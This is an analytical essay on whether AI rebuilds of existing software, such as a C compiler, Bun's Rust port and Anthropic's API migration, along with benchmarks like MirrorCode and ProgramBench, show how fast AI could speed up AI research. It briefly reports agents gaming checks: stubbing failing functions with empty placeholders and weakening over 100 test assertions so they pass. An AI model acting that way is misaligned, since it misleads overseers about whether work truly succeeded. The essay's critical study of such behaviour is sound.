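# Reimplementation versus discovery in estimates of AI research acceleration

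## The question and the terms it needs

Reimplementation means rebuilding a system whose behaviour, and often whose design, people have already settled. AI systems now rebuild in days programs that took people years, and people who forecast AI progress cite these rebuilds as evidence of how far AI could speed up AI research. But the original builders also had to decide what the program should do and find out which designs worked, and an AI that rebuilds the program starts with their answers. The strength of this evidence depends on how much of the original effort went into finding those answers, and on how much of AI research resembles the rest of the work.

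A speed ratio is the human time for a piece of work divided by the AI time for it. For one rebuild of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, the ratio ranges from 33 to 170, depending on which human work one counts. Jarred Sumner wrote Bun's first line in April 2021. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that copies of Anthropic's Claude translated the whole program into another programming language in 11 days in May 2026. Dividing five years by 11 days gives about 170. But Sumner, who works for Anthropic, also reports that the first version took him one year, which gives about 33. He guesses that three engineers would have needed about a year to make the same translation by hand, which gives about 33 in calendar time and 100 in engineers' labour.

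### The terms, tried on a calendar program

A specification determines what a system must do. It may be a document, a test suite, a working program to copy, or existing behaviour that users rely on. Design is choosing how to organise a system so that it meets its specification. Implementation turns a settled specification and design into working code, and verification establishes that the code does what it should. Discovery is finding a specification, design or result that nobody had before, and it includes learning which attempts fail.

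These terms are harder to apply than they look, and a calendar utility is a program small enough to try them on. Clark (2026), writing about a benchmark of rebuilding tasks, repeats its developers' remark that leading models of a year earlier could manage only simpler programs, "such as a calendar utility". The Unix version, cal, prints the calendar for whatever month and year the user types. Suppose the task is to write a new cal whose output matches that of an existing one character for character.

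The Open Group's *cal*, the entry for this utility in the Unix standard, contains part of the specification. It sets rules that a programmer would not guess. Dates follow the Julian calendar up to September 2, 1752 and the Gregorian calendar from September 14, so September 1752 has 19 days. Typing "cal 83" produces the year 83, not 1983. Somebody had to choose these rules, and other choices were possible. Countries changed calendars at different times, and The Open Group notes that a future version may take the user's locale into account. The standard leaves the layout "unspecified", so a builder who has only the document must choose the first day of the week and the column spacing. Those choices are part of specifying the program, even though they look like coding. A builder who also has a reference program, an existing working program whose output shows what the new one should produce,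 can run it and copy the spacing.

The output shows little of the program's design. The printed page looks the same whether the programmer computes weekdays from a formula or counts forward from a known date, and whether they treat September 1752 as a special case or write two calendars and a switch between them. Someone who sees only the output therefore has to come up with a design, which they could otherwise have taken from the source code. Verification is unusually easy because a short script can print all 119,988 months in the years 1 to 9999 from both the new program and the reference program and compare them.

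Even a program as dull as cal involved a little discovery. Earlier versions of the standard required "cal 2000" to print the current month as it fell in the year 2000. No known version of the program did that, and The Open Group eventually corrected the text to match the programs. For some years, the official specification was wrong, and the effective one was what the software did and what its users expected. Someone had to notice the error, but a person or an AI who rebuilds cal today reads the corrected sentence and spends no time on it.

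The line between specification and implementation stays blurred in two ways, however carefully one draws it. First, once a program has many users, somebody comes to depend on almost everything it observably does. A script that cuts the third column out of cal's output makes the column width part of the specification, although nobody chose the width with that in mind. Second, specifying and implementing may overlap in time. *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* opposes the view that specification should be complete before implementation begins, because people learn what they want partly by building it. If that is right, no historian of a software project could point to the week when deciding stopped and building started. The terms classify decisions rather than periods of work, which will make the original human effort hard to divide.

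### Brooks's essential and accidental difficulty

The best-known division of programming labour comes from *No Silver Bullet*, in which the computer scientist Frederick Brooks (1986) separated the essential difficulties of software, which are inherent in it, from the accidental ones, which arise from how it happens to be produced at a given time. Brooks had to correct the misreading of "accidental" as "by chance", according to Anderson's *Lecture 26* (2000). Slow machines and awkward programming languages are accidental difficulties. The essential part is the set of interlocking concepts that make up a program in any language. Brooks thought the hard part was "deciding what to say, not saying it".

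If accidental work takes up a share *a* of all effort, a tool that eliminates it multiplies productivity by 1/(1 − *a*). When *a* is one half, productivity doubles. A tenfold gain requires *a* to be nine-tenths, and Brooks believed the true share was well below that, though he gave no measurements to support this.

Brooks counted specification, design and the testing of the concept as essential work. *16. No silver bullet* (Graca, 2019) records a later gloss in which he described accident as the process of implementing the concept. An AI that receives a complete specification but has to work out the program's structure is doing essential work in Brooks's sense, so AI rebuilds can show more than accidental work taking less effort. His ceiling of 1/(1 − *a*) applies only to tools that leave essential work unchanged.

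The deeper difference is that Brooks sorted difficulties by whether better tools could ever remove them, while the distinction between reimplementation and discovery sorts them by whether somebody has already dealt with them. The calendar switch of 1752 is an essential difficulty of cal, of the kind Brooks called conformity. It is an arbitrary rule made by human institutions, and no programming language can remove it, but a rebuilder can learn it by reading one sentence. Brooks came close to this point when he recommended buying software instead of building it, because its cost had always been in development and never in replication. He also observed that even a perfect proof of correctness establishes only that a program meets its specification, and that much of the real work is debugging the specification. Most of that debugging has already been done for someone who has a reference program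 to rebuild.

### What a builder may get

Reimplementation tasks vary greatly in how much they give the implementer. The table orders kinds of task from those with the most already settled to those with the least.

| What the builder gets | What people have already settled | What is left to do |
|---|---|---|
| Source code to translate | Specification, design and most of the detailed logic | Carrying the logic into new code; verification |
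| A running program with tests | Specification, down to the exact output | Design, implementation and most of the debugging |
| Documents only | As much of the specification as someone wrote down | Filling the gaps, then design, implementation and verification |
| A goal with a numerical score | What counts as better | Finding something that raises the score |
| An open question | The question, and sometimes a way to recognise an answer | Everything else |

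Bun's translation belongs in the top row. The row below describes MirrorCode, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do on their own. The AI may run the original program any number of times and read its documentation and some sample tests, but it never sees the source code, so it has to devise the structure of the whole program. People have worked under the same terms. The programmer known as antirez recalls that Richard Stallman asked the volunteers who rebuilt the Unix tools for the GNU project to work from specifications and from running the tools, without looking at the original code.

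Gaps in the documents begin to matter when the running program is unavailable. Mercor (2026), a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers, asks models to build clones of existing products from a written specification and an empty workspace. It points out that a mature codebase already contains decisions about time zones, uniqueness constraints and error handling, which someone editing the code inherits but someone starting from the document must infer. Some documents supply more of this information than others. Antirez describes having an AI agent turn a program's source code into a specification, from which a fresh session then builds the program. The second session has only documents, but it effectively has what the first builders learned, because the specification was derived from their finished work.

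Discovery starts in the lower two rows. With a numerical score, a builder can tell better from worse without knowing in advance what will work. Lattner (2026) draws the line here in *The Claude C Compiler*, writing that current AI coding systems do well where success is measurable, and that "there is no test suite for an idea that does not exist". Lattner has spent much of his career designing compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, and his remark is a practitioner's judgement about one AI-built compiler. It draws the line a little too sharply, because some open questions come with a test. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, a podcast transcript, Greg Burnham describes a set of unsolved mathematics problems for which the contributors write checking programs, so anyone could recognise a correct answer.

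A rebuilder also knows that the thing can be built, an advantage the table doesn't list. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* mentions, as a point of fairness, that its tasks are known to be feasible and that the AI has enough information to finish them. First builders don't have that assurance. Sumner writes that projects as ambitious as Bun usually end up among the dead side projects on their author's profile page. Nobody rebuilds those projects, so even a full count of the hours behind a successful program leaves out the hours other people spent on failed attempts. In research, the failed attempts may be most of the work.

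A model trained on the original source code has more information than the task supplies, which further complicates the ladder. Epoch AI says it cannot rule out that memorisation contributed to its results.

### The argument in four steps

The reasoning that leads from a rebuild to a forecast can now be set down:

1. An AI did in time *t* a piece of work that took people time *T*.
2. People spent *T* on the same work that the AI did.
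3. AI research consists mostly of such work.
4. So AI research will speed up by a factor of about *T*/*t*.

Records of the rebuild can help us assess premise 1 by showing how long the AI ran, how many copies worked at once, how often a person stepped in, and whether the result is a finished replacement or only passes most of its tests. The estimate of human time needs as much scrutiny. Clark compares 14 hours of AI work on one MirrorCode program with an estimated 2 to 17 weeks for a human engineer. At 40 hours a week, the human would take about 6 to 49 times as long. Before the benchmark's release, Tom Adamczewski, who built it, said on the Epoch AI podcast that its human times were guesses.

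Premise 2 needs evidence about the original effort. This can come from project histories, studies of how programmers divide their time, and cases in which people rebuilt a known thing, which show how much work remains once the decisions have been made. Berry and Wing (1984) offer a reason to expect the second build to go better. They compare two successful methods, specifying then implementing and prototyping then implementing, and suggest that both may succeed because developers are thinking the problem through carefully for the second time when they implement. In an AI rebuild, somebody else has already done the first pass. The MirrorCode estimate avoids this objection because it refers to a human engineer doing the same rebuild. Premise 2 then holds by construction, and the argument depends entirely on premise 3.

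Judging premise 3 requires knowing what tasks AI researchers do and how many hours they spend on each. Much research code implements known methods, which closely resembles reimplementation. Other parts of the job depend on research taste, which is skill at choosing the ideas and experiments worth pursuing and at interpreting the results. Tests of AI on problems without a settled specification are also relevant to this premise. AI agents are usually measured by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The mix of tasks behind any time horizon matters too, because two tasks of equal length can be far apart on the ladder.

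The three premises are not enough to establish the conclusion in step 4, because research that is mostly settled work still includes other work. Suppose settled work takes up a share *p* of research time, AI does it *s* times faster, and the rest is unchanged. Research as a whole then goes faster by a factor of 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). With *p* at 0.8 and *s* at 100, that factor is a little under 5. This is Brooks's arithmetic with settled work in place of accidental work. It also assumes that tasks follow one another and that people's time sets the pace, whereas experiments on large models have to wait for computers. Assessing step 4 therefore requires evidence about whole research programmes, namely models of how labour and computing power combine and measurements of how fast AI capabilities improve.

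### Uplift and research acceleration

A ratio from a rebuild compares an AI with people. Uplift is how much faster people finish given work with AI than without it, or with one AI than with another. Research acceleration is how much faster AI capabilities improve because researchers use AI. Forecasters need estimates of research acceleration, but most of the available numbers measure the other two quantities.

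Uplift on one task can be large while the whole project speeds up very little. When pressed for a figure on the podcast, Adamczewski guessed that AI doubles his own speed, and added that people are bad at estimating this. Burnham, who runs the collection of unsolved mathematics problems, thought AI gave its contributors moderate help in writing their checking programs, but the bottleneck was having the idea for a problem.

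Uplift can also understate research acceleration, because it is measured on a given set of work, and people take on different work when implementation becomes easier. Sumner says his team would never have translated Bun by hand because they could not go a year without delivering improvements to users. Realistically, they would have kept fixing bugs one at a time. A trial that timed engineers on a fixed list of tasks would not have included that translation. If AI lets researchers run worthwhile experiments they would otherwise have skipped, the gain will count toward research acceleration but won't appear in measurements of how fast people finish tasks.

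## Three AI rebuilds and what each was given

In 2026 Anthropic employees described three large rebuilds by copies of Claude: a C compiler, a translation of Bun into Rust, and a replacement for the service that connects customers to Claude. The AI had tests and a reference program for the compiler, and the complete source code of the program it was replacing for the other two. All three accounts come from the company that sells the model, so outside checks are useful. Outsiders can read the code of the compiler and of Bun, and some have published detailed criticism, but the third system is private.

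### A C compiler built against tests and GCC

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes the earliest of the three rebuilds, from February 2026. Its author, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted to find out what the company's models could barely do, and had already given the same task to earlier versions of Claude. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on it for two weeks, writing about 100,000 lines of Rust over nearly 2,000 sessions for just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux 6.9, the core of an operating system, for three families of processor.

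Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. No agent directed the others, and Carlini let each one pick whatever problem seemed most obvious. An agent claimed its task by writing a text file that the others could see, did the work and merged the result into the shared version. A script then started a new session.

C has had a published standard since 1989, so what a C compiler should do was already defined. Carlini also required that the compiler have no outside dependencies, be compatible with the established compiler GCC, be able to compile Linux, and be designed to support several kinds of processor. He specified one part of the design, an internal representation of the program in which each variable receives a value only once, which makes the code easier to optimise. He gave no instructions on how to build any of this.

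Carlini put most of his own effort into the environment the agents worked in. An agent working unattended will satisfy whatever check it has, so the checks had to be nearly perfect. He looked for good existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built open-source programs with the new compiler, and designed further tests to catch the mistakes he saw Claude making. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added an automatic check that stopped agents from merging such changes. Long test output crowded out useful information, so the tests printed a few lines and logged the rest. Agents would also spend hours running tests, so he gave them a quick option that ran a 1% or 10% sample.

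While hundreds of separate tests were failing, 16 agents could work on 16 problems. But compiling Linux was a single task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. To get around this, Carlini wrote a script that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random remainder with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the new compiler's files contained no fatal error. If it failed, the script recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again. Halving the suspect files each time finds one bad file among a thousand in about ten builds. Agents could then work on different bugs in different files. Some failures appeared only when two particular files were both compiled with the new compiler, and finding those pairs took a further search.

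GCC therefore supplied both examples of correct output and a way to locate mistakes. The second was a large advantage, because someone writing the first compiler for a system has no correct one to mix with their own.

The compiler passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's own "torture" tests, and compiled large programs such as the database PostgreSQL, but it could not replace GCC. Its code for the first stage of starting Linux on a PC exceeded 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows only 32, so it called GCC for that stage. Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a runnable file, were unfinished and buggy. Even with all optimisations on, it produced slower programs than GCC with all optimisations off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults and mostly failed. These were the limits of one model in early 2026. High test scores had already proved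 a poor guide to working software, because a compiler built by the model's predecessor, Opus 4.5, passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

Lattner went through the repository, including its history and design documents, and found a conventional compiler. The first major commit set out the basic architecture almost in one go. It followed the structure that university courses teach and that GCC and LLVM, the compiler framework Lattner is known for, both use. Some details are closer to LLVM than a textbook would explain, such as an internal instruction called GetElementPtr, which is LLVM's unusual name for computing the address of an item inside a larger structure. Lattner concluded that Claude had in effect translated large parts of GCC and LLVM into Rust. He didn't fault Claude for this, since he had learned from GCC when he built a C compiler himself.

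This complicates Carlini's description of the project as a clean-room implementation. The agents had no internet access, but they had been trained on decades of compiler code. Lattner inferred the borrowing from resemblance, which cannot show how much came from remembered source code and how much from common knowledge of the field. Either way, the agents inherited most of the design. They therefore started with more than the tests and running program that would put this compiler in the second row of the previous section's ladder of tasks, next to the MirrorCode tasks.

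Lattner also thought that several design choices served to pass the tests, where a human engineer would have built something more general. He expected the compiler to do poorly on programs unlike those in its test suite, and thought its reported bugs confirmed this. His summary was "I see nothing novel in this implementation". He argued that progress in compilers had historically come from new ideas about how to represent and optimise programs, and he found none here. This is to be expected, since the task rewarded correct output but not a new architecture.

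No speed ratio for the compiler is very informative. Carlini says only that it cost a fraction of what he would have needed to write it himself, and he does not report how many hours he spent on the tests. A ratio based on GCC's age is inflated, because much of GCC's history went into optimisations that the new compiler lacks. GCC first appeared in 1987, and dividing its age by two weeks gives a ratio of about 1,000. Lattner compared the new compiler to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project. Measured against such a team, the ratio would be a small fraction of 1,000.

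### Bun's translation from Zig to Rust

For Bun, the AI started with a finished program of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Sumner was tired of the resulting crashes and memory leaks, and Rust's compiler rejects many of the errors that cause them. He asked for a mechanical translation into Rust that changed as little behaviour as possible and resembled the Zig closely enough for his team to keep maintaining the code.

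He also had an unusually good test suite for the purpose. Bun's developers had written it in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both versions. Tests written in Zig would have needed translation, and a mistake in translating them could have hidden the same mistake in the program. On one version of Linux, the suite contained 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million checks.

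Sumner began by spending about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in the Zig code should map onto Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions down as a porting guide. A second document recorded information that the Zig code left implicit. Rust requires programmers to make clear how long each piece of data stays valid and which part of the program must release it. Zig programmers need to know this too, but they don't have to write it down. Agents traced the fields of every data structure through the program and proposed a lifetime for each difficult field. Two reviewing agents looked for faults in each proposal, and Sumner read the result himself.

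Sumner then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. One agent translated each file, two others checked it against the original and the rulebook, and a fourth applied their corrections. He kept this arrangement for the whole project. The reviewers worked in separate sessions, couldn't see the translating agent's reasoning, and were told to look for reasons the code would fail. In one case they caught a memory bug in code that Rust's compiler had accepted. The code handed a data channel to another library to close, but freed the channel's memory before the library had finished with it.

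The full run went wrong within about two minutes, when agents sharing one copy of the code began hiding and discarding each other's changes. Sumner banned the commands responsible and split the work among four copies of the code, with 16 agents on each. At their peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, none of which worked yet. He also wanted the Rust version divided into about 100 separately compiled parts, whereas the Zig version had been a single unit. Untangling the dependencies between those parts exposed some 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents used as their to-do list. This reorganisation and the lifetimes required design work, so even in a translation from source code, the original did not supply the whole design.

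When told to make all the parts compile, some agents did so by replacing the functions that failed with empty placeholders. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and both habits stopped within hours. The agents then worked through the failing tests. Two days after the first complete test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23, and on May 14 the suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

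The work up to that point cost around $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers. Sumner wrote little or none of the code. For most of the 11 days he read the agents' output, and when something went wrong he changed their instructions instead of correcting the result by hand. He also compared many passages of Zig and Rust side by side, checked that the tests were running and that no agent had arranged to skip them, tried the program out, and decided when to merge it. The number of days reflects little of the skill involved in this work, which Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, called "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

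By July users had found 19 regressions, features that worked in the Zig version but failed in the new one. Sumner reports that his team fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, a Zig assertion, a line that checks whether something is true, runs in every build of the program, but the Rust equivalent the agents chose is left out of the released build. One of these lines also added a file to a list, which the program needed, so the program worked in the developers' build and failed in the released one. In another case, an agent had left a temporary value in place, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, fewer than some real projects needed.

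The main technical criticism came from Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and whose relations with Bun's team had broken down. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) pointed out that the case for merging a million lines nobody had fully read depended on the test suite, which had failed to catch the bugs that made Sumner want to leave Zig. He questioned why the same suite should be good enough for the new code. Kelley also disputed the benefits. Sumner credits a speed gain of 2% to 5% to a cross-language optimisation that, according to Kelley, Zig had always offered. Much of the reduction in the program's size came from separate engineering that the team could have done in Zig.

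AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defended the rewrite by pointing to its procedure, including the rulebook, the trial on three files, the reviewers and the full test suite. A good procedure reduces the number of errors that reach the tests, but it does not reveal which errors the tests miss, so this reply does not answer Kelley's objection. The objection applies less strongly to the memory errors, because Rust's compiler checks for them independently of the tests, but about 4% of the new code is in blocks where Rust allows operations that the compiler cannot verify. For all other errors the objection is right in principle, and the 19 regressions are examples of errors that a suite with over a million checks missed.

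The evidence from use is fairly reassuring. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on the Rust version since June 17, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. In July, Willison confirmed that his own copy of Claude Code contained the Rust version, and he thought it was running on millions of devices. At that time, Bun's developers still offered the Rust version to their other users only as a preview.

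The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, whom Willison quoted on the day of the merge, drew a broad conclusion from the rebuild. He said that Bun could now be in almost any language within "a week or two", and that Rust itself had become expendable. That may be true of Bun, which has complete source code to translate from and tests that run against any version, both of which would still be there for the next translation. A project whose tests were patchy, or tied to its current language, would be harder to translate.

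### Anthropic's Messages API and the requirements nobody wrote down

The third rebuild also started from source code. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes rebuilding the interface that customers' programs and Anthropic's own applications use to send requests to Claude. Traffic through it grew roughly 1,800-fold between early 2024 and autumn 2026. The Rust version needed about 70% less processor time per request than the existing Python one, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026). Writing the new version was again quick, with Claude finishing a first version of the central part in about a week, but the difficulty came afterwards.

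In April 2026 the new code passed about 98% of its tests. When Anthropic compared the two versions on inputs from real use, their results matched for only about a quarter of the inputs.

Both figures can be true of the same program, because a test usually checks one behaviour, while a real request uses many and matches only if all of them do. Suppose the new code reproduces each small behaviour with probability 0.98, independently of the others. A request that uses 69 of them will then match completely about a quarter of the time (0.98^69 ≈ 0.25). Real differences are not independent, and a single difference in something that most requests use would also make most requests fail to match. In either case, a 98% pass rate is a poor guide to how many customers would notice a change.

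The pass rate also overstated the rebuild's success. More than 100 of the test assertions had become weaker than the originals. An assertion that once required an exact error message might now require only that some error occurs. A count of deleted or skipped tests would not reveal the problem, because the weakened tests still exist and pass. Carlini had warned that agents solve the wrong problem when the check is imperfect. Passing the check is even weaker evidence if agents can also edit it.

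Anthropic used the old system to test the new one. The technique is older than AI coding, and GitHub published a tool for it in 2016. Engineers run real requests through both versions and compare the responses, while customers still receive the old version's answers. Each difference becomes a bug report. At Anthropic, teams of Claude agents traced the differences to their causes and fixed them.

This comparison can recover a requirement that no document contains. Suppose the Python version leaves out a field when it is empty, while the Rust version includes the field and marks it as empty. The documentation permits both, and no test covers the case. A customer's program that checks only whether the field is present would take the wrong path with the Rust version. The customer may not know that their program depends on this, and the engineers don't know either. The comparison flags the difference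 the first time such a request comes through, because the old program's behaviour contains the requirement even though nobody could have listed it. The script in the previous section that cuts a column out of cal's output depends on cal in the same way.

Comparison has limits. Some differences are legitimate, such as the time of day or a randomly generated identifier, and someone has to tell the system to ignore them. Comparison also cannot distinguish a quirk that customers rely on from an accident that nobody would miss, so the safe course is to copy both. Rare behaviour takes a long time to appear. If a quirk affects one request in a million, engineers need to compare about three million requests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A service as busy as this one handles that many quickly, but some behaviour appears only in unusual combinations or under heavy load.

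Public traffic moved to the Rust version in September, at least four months after the April comparison. Measuring to the first version gives a speed ratio more than 15 times as high as measuring to the switch. Some of the delay may have come from caution or other priorities. Human programmers would also have had to verify a rewrite, so a fair ratio would include verification time for both the AI and the humans. Anthropic similarly concludes that many problems suit AI because checking a solution is easier than finding one, but that in a live system checking can be harder.

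This case also shows that a rebuild leaves out some of the original work, such as making the discoveries, but adds some that the original builders never did. The first developers of the interface wrote code, and customers came to rely on whatever it did. The people who replaced it had to find out what all of that behavior was, quirks included. A working program already embodied every decision, but it still took months to be confident that the new program preserved them all.

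### The speed ratio for Bun, worked twice

Both speed ratios for Bun divide a human time by the AI's 11 days. The ratio is about 33 if the human time is the year that Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed to translate the code by hand, and about 170 if it is the five years since he began the program.

Only the first ratio compares times for the same job. The three imagined engineers have the same Zig code as Claude, the same tests, and the same instruction to change nothing. The people who worked on Bun for five years had none of these when they started. They chose which features to include, tried designs, released versions, answered bug reports, and wrote the tests that later made the translation possible. Claude did not repeat that work, so the ratio of 170 compares times for two different jobs.

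The smaller ratio, 33, has a different weakness. It relies on Sumner's estimate that three engineers would have needed a year, and no team did the work by hand, so there is no record to check the estimate against. If the true time were six months, the ratio would be about 17, and if it were two years, about 66. Sumner also made the estimate after the AI had succeeded, but he knew the code better than anyone and had once translated a smaller program by hand. The estimate doesn't look inflated. Three engineers sharing 535,496 lines over a year of 250 working days would each have to translate and debug more than 700 lines a day. If people can't work that fast, the true ratio is higher than 33.

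The AI's time in the ratio also depends on the endpoint chosen. The 11-day figure ends when the code had passed its tests and Sumner merged it, but he was not yet confident enough to release it. Claude Code began using it 45 days after the work started. The table gives the ratio for each choice.

| Human work counted | AI time up to the merge (11 days) | AI time up to its release in Claude Code (45 days) |
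|---|---|---|
| Estimated translation by hand, 1 year | 33 | 8 |
| Original development, about 5 years | 170 | 41 |

The better figure is 33 if Sumner's imagined year ends with passing tests and 8 if it ends with a version fit for users, but he does not specify which. The highest and lowest numbers in the table differ by a factor of about 20, although all describe the same piece of AI work.

The two rows don't show that four-fifths of the original effort on Bun went into discovery, meaning finding out what to build, even though building it took five years and translating it would take one. These are calendar times, and the number of people working on Bun changed over the five years, so the labour behind each figure is different. Some of that time went into supporting users and writing code that was later replaced. The human effort that the AI's 11 days are measured against was also, to a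 considerable extent, reimplementation. Sumner began Bun by translating part of an existing program, esbuild, by hand and line for line from the language Go into Zig. Much of what he added afterwards reproduced the behaviour of Node.js, the established program for running JavaScript outside a browser.

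## Benchmarks that supply more or less of the specification

A single rebuild cannot show how much the AI depended on the tests, documents and programs it started with. Benchmarks are more useful for this because they set many tasks under the same conditions. Three from 2026 differ in how much of the specification they supply. MirrorCode supplies a running program, its documentation and most of the tests. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) supplies the program and its documentation but no tests. *SWE-Recreation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) supplies only an application's screen, which the AI has to explore as a new user would.

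| Benchmark | What the AI gets | What the score measures | Best result at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCode (June) | Running program, documentation, about two-thirds of the tests | How often the new program passes every test | 56% |
| ProgramBench (May) | Running program, documentation | How often the new program passes every test | 0 of 200 programs |
| SWE-Recreation (November) | The screen of a running application | Average credit per requirement, including part marks | 0.53 out of 1 |

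The scores do not fall steadily as the AI gets less of the specification, and SWE-Recreation's 0.53 is on a different scale from the other two. The benchmarks that produced 56% and zero have the same pass mark, but the gap between them could still have several causes besides the missing tests.

### MirrorCode and the gotree estimate

Many coding benchmarks limit the AI to between $1 and $10 of computing per task. MirrorCode's budgets are far larger, and one run on a large task lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The agent can score its code against the visible tests any number of times while it works. The other tests stay hidden, so an agent can't pass by storing a table of known answers. Scoring takes place in an environment without the original program, so the new program can't call it.

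Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate at release, 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* adds that every model failed the most complex tasks. The largest of the 25 target programs have roughly 100,000 lines. Before the release, Adamczewski said on Epoch AI's podcast that his best guess was that AI could also finish programs of that size with a larger budget.

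The first section compared 14 hours of AI work with 2 to 17 human weeks. That work was rebuilding gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it for $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, missing an edge case in a little-used command for date annotations. This counts as a failure under MirrorCode's rule, but Epoch AI calls the result near-perfect, which seems fair.

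Epoch AI's estimate of the human time is a judgement, and its wide range suggests how uncertain it is. On the podcast, Adamczewski guessed that an experienced engineer would take multiple weeks to rebuild another target of about 16,000 lines, a program that converts the text format Markdown into web pages. He called the guess "extremely speculative". The conclusion about cost is more robust than the one about speed. At 40 hours a week, the range implies that the AI did the work for between $0.37 and $3.14 per hour of human labour. If the true human time were only one week, the figure would still be about $6.

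This estimate counts the weeks an engineer would need to rebuild gotree while able to run the finished program, read its manual and check each command against the sample tests. It leaves out the time gotree's developers spent deciding which commands biologists would want and what each should print. The resulting speed ratio of 6 to 49 therefore cannot be used to estimate how long an AI would take to come up with a program as useful as gotree.

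A commenter on the announcement objected that most of the target programs are collections of standard, separate functions, and that the training data contain plenty of examples of each. Gotree fits this description fairly well, with 16,000 lines spread over 40 commands, or about 400 lines per command. The human engineer would benefit from the same structure, so the objection doesn't undermine the ratio for gotree, but it is a good reason not to apply that ratio to programs whose parts depend heavily on one another. Carlini's agents had difficulty with this kind of interdependence when they moved from hundreds of separate tests to the Linux kernel.

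### Taking the sample tests away

ProgramBench, by Yang and colleagues, tests whether an AI can rebuild 200 open-source programs, from small utilities to the video converter FFmpeg and the database SQLite. The median program has about 8,600 lines of code, 22 contributors and nearly eight years of history. The AI can run the original program but cannot open the file to see how it works. It has no internet access and may use any programming language and any structure. Another AI agent, which had the source code, wrote the hidden tests and kept adding more to cover more of the code. On average, the tests run about 80% of a program's lines.

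None of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tested passed every test for any program. *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had solved one of the 200 programs by July. All of these models predate GPT-6, so current models probably do better.

Opus 4.7 had the best result on both benchmarks, but the sample tests may not account for the whole gap between its two scores, because the programs and the amount of effort also differed. Running Opus cost an average of $3.81 per ProgramBench task, against $251 on gotree. ProgramBench's strict pass mark does not explain the gap, since lowering it from all of the tests to 95% of them raises Opus's score only to 3%.

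ProgramBench also stops every run after six hours, but in 98% of runs the agent declared itself finished before reaching any limit. Spending more didn't reliably improve results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost seven times as much per task as Opus 4.7 but produced fewer programs that passed 95% of their tests.

The early finishes suggest that the sample tests help an agent judge whether it has finished. In principle, a running program is a complete specification without them, since the AI can type any command and see the correct output. Yang and colleagues also checked that no hidden test uses an option missing from the program's documentation. But the number of possible commands is unlimited, and the sample tests show which ones matter. A MirrorCode agent whose program fails 300 visible tests knows that it hasn't finished and has 300 places to start, while a ProgramBench agent has to think of inputs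 it hasn't tried and can easily stop because it believes it has tried enough. Adamczewski similarly remarked of MirrorCode that on such precisely specified tasks the AI has a sense of how far along it is.

### Writing the behaviour down before coding

This explanation is plausible, but comparing MirrorCode with ProgramBench can't confirm it, because they differ in too many other ways. Chen and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment. They kept ProgramBench's programs, hidden tests and coding agent, but added an earlier stage in which a separate agent, running the same model, explores the program and describes its behavior under six headings, including options, error patterns and edge cases. The coding agent then gets this description along with the usual program and documentation.

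All four models improved. GPT-5.5's average share of tests passed rose from 59.0% to 65.1%, and the other three gained between 2.7 and 7.2 percentage points. The change was clearer near the top of the scale, where the share of GPT-5.5's programs that passed at least 95% of their tests rose from 1.5% to 6.5%. In a smaller trial, one model's scores with three different document formats were within two points of one another, and all were higher than its score with no document.

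The experiment measures the effect of exploring the program first and keeping notes, not the effect of a missing specification, because the coding agent could have learned everything in the document by running the program. Agents without notes lost information they already had. One of the programs, gomplate, fills in text templates using a large library of functions. An agent running GPT-5.5 obtained the full list of function groups at its fourth step, but six of those groups never came up again in its remaining 25 steps. Its finished program left them out and failed 126 tests.

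Part of the gain may come from doing more work, since the extra stage raised GPT-5.5's cost per task from $2.54 to $5.85. Chen and colleagues reply that the original agents all stopped by choice, so a larger budget would not have helped them. But an agent that stops too early might do better if its instructions told it to spend another $3 checking its work. A comparison with such an agent would show how much the written document adds.

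Ordinary implementation errors seem to account for much of the shortfall on ProgramBench. Chen and colleagues examined 50 failed tests by hand, all from runs in which the agent had the written document. In 52% of them, the document described the behaviour correctly and completely, but the agent still implemented it incorrectly. In 40%, the document omitted the behaviour, described it too vaguely or described it wrongly. The remaining 8% were faults in the test environment. The sample is small, so the true share of implementation errors could easily be 40% or 65%. Agents without the document presumably fail for lack of information more often.

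Even with the extra stage, the agents' exploratory commands ran only about 60% of the lines in the original programs, so the hidden tests must reach some code that the agents never ran.

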